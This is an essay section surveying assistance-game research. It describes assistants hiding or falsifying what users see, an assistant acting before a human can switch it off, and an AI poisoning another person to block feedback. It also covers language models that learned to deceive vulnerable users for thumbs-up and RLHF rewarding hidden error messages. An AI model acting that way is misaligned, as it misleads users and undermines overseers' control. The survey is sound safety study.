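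If the first group's choices returned to those of the second, the adviser had changed beliefs or passing moods. If the choices stayed different but the trade-offs matched, surface preferences had changed but deeper values had not, as the reply predicts. If the trade-offs had also changed, and people applied the new ones to matters the adviser had never discussed, the adviser had probably changed something deeper. The researchers would still need a human model to infer values from answers and choices, and they should fix that model before seeing the results, because otherwise they could adjust it to explain any outcome. If the trade-offs did not change, that would be evidence only about this adviser over those months, and would not rule out a change by a more capable system or by one with years to work.

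## 2020 to 2026: what an assistant with a correct model may still do

An assistant can serve a fixed true reward, have a correct model of Ana, and still have a reason to hide things from her. The 2016 identity implies only that such an assistant cannot expect to shift its own belief about her reward in a chosen direction. It does not limit how the assistant influences her beliefs about the world or what other people's assistants learn.

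### When each side sees only part of the world

In the original assistance game, both players see the whole state, so neither can hide any of it from the other. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) drops that assumption. Its game keeps the shared reward and the fixed θ that only the human observes, but adds a rule O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A), which gives the probability of what the human and the assistant will each observe, given the new state and both their actions. The assistant can therefore choose an action for its effect on what the human sees.

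An action *interferes with observations* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and earned the same immediate reward, but given the person a strictly more informative observation. One observation is strictly more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first, by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but not the first from the second.

The assistant often does best by revealing everything. Suppose it tries to install CUDA, a software package, on a remote machine with logging off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, she can see when the installation fails and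 runs the experiment only when it succeeds, which raises the average to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the assistant observes nothing that the person doesn't also observe, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference with her observations.

### Hiding what would mislead her

An assistant that knows more than the person can have a reason to hide information. In another example, the person asks for a list of the available CUDA versions and installs one. Only some of them work with the other software on the machine, and only the assistant knows which. It can remove versions from the list, but it cannot send her a message. The outcome is worth 1 if the version she installs is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

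Suppose four versions are available and only one is compatible. If she sees all four, she picks the right one a quarter of the time. If the assistant hides the other three, she picks it every time. The best assistant therefore removes true information from her screen, and she can take the shortened list at face value and still choose correctly. The formal version of this example has only one possible reward function, so the assistant has nothing to learn about what she wants and cannot be steering its own learning.

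Emmons and colleagues explain how this fits with the theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. A person who doesn't know why versions are missing learns less from a shortened list than from a full one. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shortened list which ones are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. They proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference if one judges the assistant's whole policy in this way, rather than each action separately. They call the hiding interference, not deception, because a person who knows the policy can still hold accurate probabilities about the world. Someone who doesn't know the policy may wrongly conclude that the missing versions don't exist.

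The incentive disappears if the assistant can send her unlimited messages without penalty, because it can then show her the full list and say which versions work. Emmons and colleagues caution that real people need time to read messages and may misunderstand them.

Private knowledge could also lead an assistant to act without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a game in which the assistant can let a person decide whether to switch it off, but each of them sees only part of the situation. Suppose an action is worth 10 if a machine is sound and −10 if it isn't. The assistant has run a test and is 95% sure the machine is sound, but the person sees a faulty warning light and would switch the assistant off. Acting at once is worth 9 on average and waiting for her decision is worth 0, so an assistant with accurate beliefs about her and the machine would not wait.

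### Hiding as a way of asking

The assistant may also need information from the person. In the next example from Emmons and colleagues, she chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether the processor is Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference and must later choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. Her own choice is worth up to 1, and the assistant's is worth 10 if it matches her preference and 0 if it doesn't.

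Suppose both machines on offer are CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD, and all her possible preferences are equally likely. If the display is accurate, she picks the brand she likes, which is worth 1. The assistant learns nothing about her stronger preference, between CPUs and GPUs, so its later guess is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the assistant disguises one of the two as a GPU machine, it learns that preference from her choice, and the later decision is worth 10. She gets her favorite brand only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average, for a total of 10.5.

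The assistant uses the false display as a question. As with the search through Ana's café receipts, it expects to become certain but can't predict the answer, so it is seeking information and not steering. But this person believes the display, so she thinks she can have a machine that doesn't exist.

The motive depends on her choosing whatever gives her the best immediate outcome. An optimal player could tell the assistant what it needs by using a code, such as picking the machine on the left if she prefers GPUs, and the assistant would have no need to disguise anything. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she would have to ignore which of the two machines she liked. Letting the assistant send her messages does not help, since it is her preferences that are missing. Letting her send messages does. She can then pick her favorite brand and state her other preference, for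 a total of 11. (If the assistant has private knowledge too, removing both motives takes a channel in each direction.)

Stating her preference has only a small advantage in this example. If the time and effort it took lowered her reward by more than 0.5, the disguise would score higher again. Emmons and colleagues had such cases in mind, where an assistant has many decisions to make and asking about each would be a burden. The rewards they use do not include any dislike of being misled. If being misled lowered her reward by more than 4.5, even an assistant that couldn't hear from her would show her the accurate display.

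Researchers also build this kind of influence into robots on purpose. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that plays hide and seek. The robot knows the routes a hider might follow but not which one the hider has chosen, and acts to make the hider reveal the choice. In the test with a human player, one of the researchers controlled the hider, so the test shows little about how other people would respond.

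### Sparing her a close decision

The third motive can arise even when neither the person nor the assistant has private knowledge. It arises when the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that her choices follow the e^(β × value) rule from the coffee example, so she errs more often when the options are close in value. Suppose she must run a command with one of two flags. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which identifies the right flag and gives its value, or a summary that only identifies the right flag. With the summary, she values the right flag at the average, 4.

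When β is 1, her results are:

| What she reads | Chance of the wrong flag | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual, right flag worth 1 | 26.9% | 0.731 |
| Full manual, right flag worth 7 | 0.1% | 6.994 |
| Full manual, both cases together | 13.5% | 3.862 |
| Summary | 1.8% | 3.928 |

The assistant shows her the summary. She then chooses slightly less carefully when the stakes are high, but no longer chooses almost at random when they are low. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is also easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include this effect.

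The gain is only 0.066, and when β is below about 0.77 in this example, the full manual is better. Emmons and colleagues proved that more information is at least as good when β is small enough, and that hiding information is better when β is large enough and the extra detail concerns only how much better the best option is. They print the second inequality the wrong way round, but their proof and this example both support the direction given here. There are theorems showing that a communication channel removes the other two motives, but there is none for this one. Neither player in the example has private information to share.

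### An experiment with five products

Emmons and colleagues measured how these motives trade off in a simulated shopping game. Each of five products has two attributes, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a product is worth their sum. The person sees one attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the other attribute of some or all of them. The assistant must hide a fixed number of products, from zero to four, and the person chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the attribute she sees. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest values on the other attribute, counting any value it can't see as 0.5.

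Each setting had 30,000 trials. With the assistant seeing two attributes, β ranged from 0.01 to 100. At 0.01 the person chooses almost at random, and the assistant did best by hiding four products and so making the choice itself. As she became more reliable, hiding many products did more harm, because it discarded information only she could see.

They report the payoffs as curves, but the rules give exact averages for a person who always picks the best product she can see:

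| Products hidden | Assistant sees no attributes | Assistant sees two | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.352 | 1.383 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.333 | 1.417 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.292 | 1.417 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.208 | 1.333 |

An assistant should hide more the more extra knowledge it has, and nothing if it has none. The simulation showed this pattern. An algorithm stood in for the person, so the experiment does not measure how real shoppers would choose or whether they would object.

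### Steering someone else's assistant

An assistant that cannot gain by steering its own learning may gain by steering another assistant's. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes a game in which two people each have an AI that makes vaccines. The people may want different mixes of two types, and each AI learns its own person's wishes from what they say. One AI can poison the other AI's person, who then gives no feedback.

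Ward explained the game without numbers, so suppose that each AI makes ten batches, that Ana values only type 1, at 1 per batch, and that her neighbor Ben values only type 2. Ana's assistant knows what both of them value. If it leaves Ben alone, he tells his assistant to make type 2, and Ana gets 10 from her own assistant. If it poisons him, his assistant has to guess and makes five batches of each type, so Ana gets 15. Keeping Ben's assistant from learning what he values adds 5 for Ana, so her assistant does better by poisoning him unless she would dislike the poisoning by more than that.

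Ana's reward is fixed here, and her assistant makes no mistake about her or Ben. Everitt and colleagues' result about the incentives an agent can have regarding its data doesn't apply, because Ben's answers affect the world through someone other than Ana's assistant.

Ward's remedy is to build a *shared value prior* into each agent, the assumption that all people have similar rewards. What Ben says is then evidence about Ana's reward. Suppose her assistant doesn't yet know which type she wants and gives an 80% chance that Ben wants the same. If it listens to Ben and makes what he asks for, it expects 8 good batches of its own and 8 from Ben's assistant. If it poisons him, it expects 5 from each, so it lets him speak.

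In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah called this a temporary solution at best, because an agent that has learned all it can about its reward will start to manipulate. He was also wary of building in an assumption that might be false. In this example, Ana's assistant regains its motive to poison Ben when it learns that he disagrees with her. Learning what Ana wants is not enough, because as long as the assistant thinks Ben probably agrees with her, it expects 18 from leaving him alone and 15 from poisoning him.

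Ward had already listed both of Shah's problems, along with others. Influencing someone may be worth more than listening to them, and some manipulation is informative, as when a threat reveals what a person is willing to give up. An agent might also interrogate Ben to learn about Ana. Ward told Shah he wasn't sure he endorsed the prior, but an assumption about the training environment seemed to him the right type of solution.

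### People who mislead a shared assistant

People can steer an assistant too. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that in the one-person game, the human's best strategy depends on what the robot currently believes, so she has a reason to influence that belief. She uses this influence to teach the robot, because they share an objective. When a robot serves several people and maximises the total of their rewards, no single person shares its objective.

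*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a theorem Allan Gibbard proved about voting applies to learning from demonstrations when people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstration itself. In that case, if a deterministic rule for turning demonstrations into robot behavior gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, the rule must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide.

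They also tested a standard inverse reinforcement learning method that pools demonstrations from two simulated people on a small grid. The first person valued two of the grid's three features, at 0.9 and 1. Honest demonstration was best for the first person when the second wanted only the feature valued at 0.9. When the second wanted only the third feature, a solver found a misleading path that served the first person better than an honest one.

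People have less reason to lie when their demonstrations affect their own reward. In another of their games, people take turns choosing among options and receive the reward for each choice, and then the robot makes one choice for everyone. Suppose a person's favorite option is worth 0.5 to her and the next best is worth 0.4. Each misleading choice loses her at least 0.1, and influencing the robot's choice gains her at most 0.5, so she can never benefit from lying more than five times. Over 50 turns, she has no reason to mislead the robot more than 10% of the time. With three people, three options and equal time for demonstration and use, one ninth of all preference profiles let someone manipulate the robot if people announce their favorites but not if they demonstrate them.

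Fickinger and colleagues proved that a robot that learns from several people's favorites can go on losing reward at every step, even if everyone chooses honestly. Suppose two people value option A at 0.51 and option B at 0.49, and a third values only B, at 1. If everyone picks a favorite, A wins by two to one, although A is worth 1.02 in total and B is worth 1.98. The researchers proposed a method that lets each person carry out each option only once, which encourages them to reveal their whole ranking.

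In a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that people reveal their preferences through their own work if the game is "collegial" enough, meaning that they earn enough of the reward through their own actions. A robot with a correct model of strategic people would allow for their lies, so its expected posterior would still equal its prior, but it would learn less from their behavior.

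### AssistanceZero

Most of these results come from games small enough to solve by hand. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a much larger game, helping a player build a house in Minecraft. Only the player sees the plan. The building area is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks with ten block types, which allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

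Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through future moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the plan and the player's next action. The best assistant trained with PPO, a common algorithm that learns directly from reward, built about 7% of the house for a simulated player, while AssistanceZero built 27%. To reach 7%, Laidlaw and colleagues had to reward the PPO assistant only for its own blocks. They warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the human from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

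They compared eight human models, using recordings of five people playing 18 games. Models that played to maximise reward built much faster than people do, and models that only imitated people built too slowly. They chose one that combines imitation with search. After ten minutes it had completed 75% of a house on average, compared with 80% for real people. Using this simulated player, they compared their assistant with two alternatives:

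| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the player | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained to predict players | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with different assistants. They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and several were impressed that it removed a whole set of wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

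None of these measurements concerns steering. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on human feedback, but they did not test this. Their argument covers deception to win approval, but not an assistant that hides CUDA versions to help someone choose. They also did not compare their assistant with full *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that human raters prefer, because RLHF did not fit the game easily.

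The design also lets researchers test the single-model condition. When the assistant plans, it samples the player's next action from one output of the network and scores the result with the plan predicted by another. Taylor's two-model agent combined its forecast and its interpretation in the same way. Here both outputs learn from the same simulated games, so they would agree if they learned perfectly, but trained networks agree only approximately. For each action the assistant considers, researchers could average its predicted plan over the player's possible responses and compare this average with its current prediction. A consistent gap would show that the assistant expects some actions to push its belief in a known direction.

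### Language models and their users

Developers of language models have begun to borrow ideas from assistance games. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the user's intent is the hidden θ. To make the test more realistic, it gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user it talks to, so an assistant that does well has coped with one wrong model.

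In an assistance game, information is valuable only to the extent that it improves later choices. Rewarding a model directly for learning about the user is a different design, and it can go wrong without any steering. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that earned reward for the information it obtained from a simulated user. The simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its goal in response to any vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add, so the agent learned to ask vague questions. It scored well in training but did badly on tasks that required precise questions. The remedy was to train it with a stricter simulated user.

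Other models learn from users' approval alone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on simulated user feedback such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with the rest, which made the problem harder to detect.

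Real feedback can favor the wrong things even without manipulation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports on training with users' "Love" reactions to responses. Across ten past model updates, the predicted rate of these reactions correlated with the actual rate at 0.95. But the paper warns that using this signal alone would put too much weight on positive tone, and it recommends separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

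A model rewarded for a thumbs up has no hidden θ. It resembles the learner in the A and B example that took Ana's answer as the definition of its goal and valued forcing the answer at 10. Williams and Carroll's results are evidence that training can find such strategies and target them at people who are susceptible to them, but not that a Bayesian value learner would want to use them. That learner would learn nothing about what the user wanted from a thumbs up it had obtained by trickery.

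The results apply more directly to a value learner whose designer combines a good predictor of users with a crude rule for interpreting what they do. If the rule counts every thumbs up as sincere, the learner has two models and the same reason to target vulnerable users. RLHF can come close to this. Emmons and colleagues note that RLHF can be described as an assistance game in which the person's only actions are choices between pairs of outcomes. They contrast their assistant that turns logging on with an earlier finding by Lang and others that RLHF can reward a model for hiding error messages from its raters.

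Laidlaw and colleagues outline a way to train a language model in an assistance game, in which a second model scores each conversation against a description of the user's task that the assistant never sees. Researchers could compare this directly with training on thumbs up by training one copy of a model each way, using the same simulated users, 2% of them vulnerable. If only the copy trained on thumbs up learned to deceive the vulnerable users, that would support the 2016 argument in a working system. If both did, the researchers would need to check whether the assistance-game copy had fooled the scoring model, in which case its scores would no longer depend only on the task.
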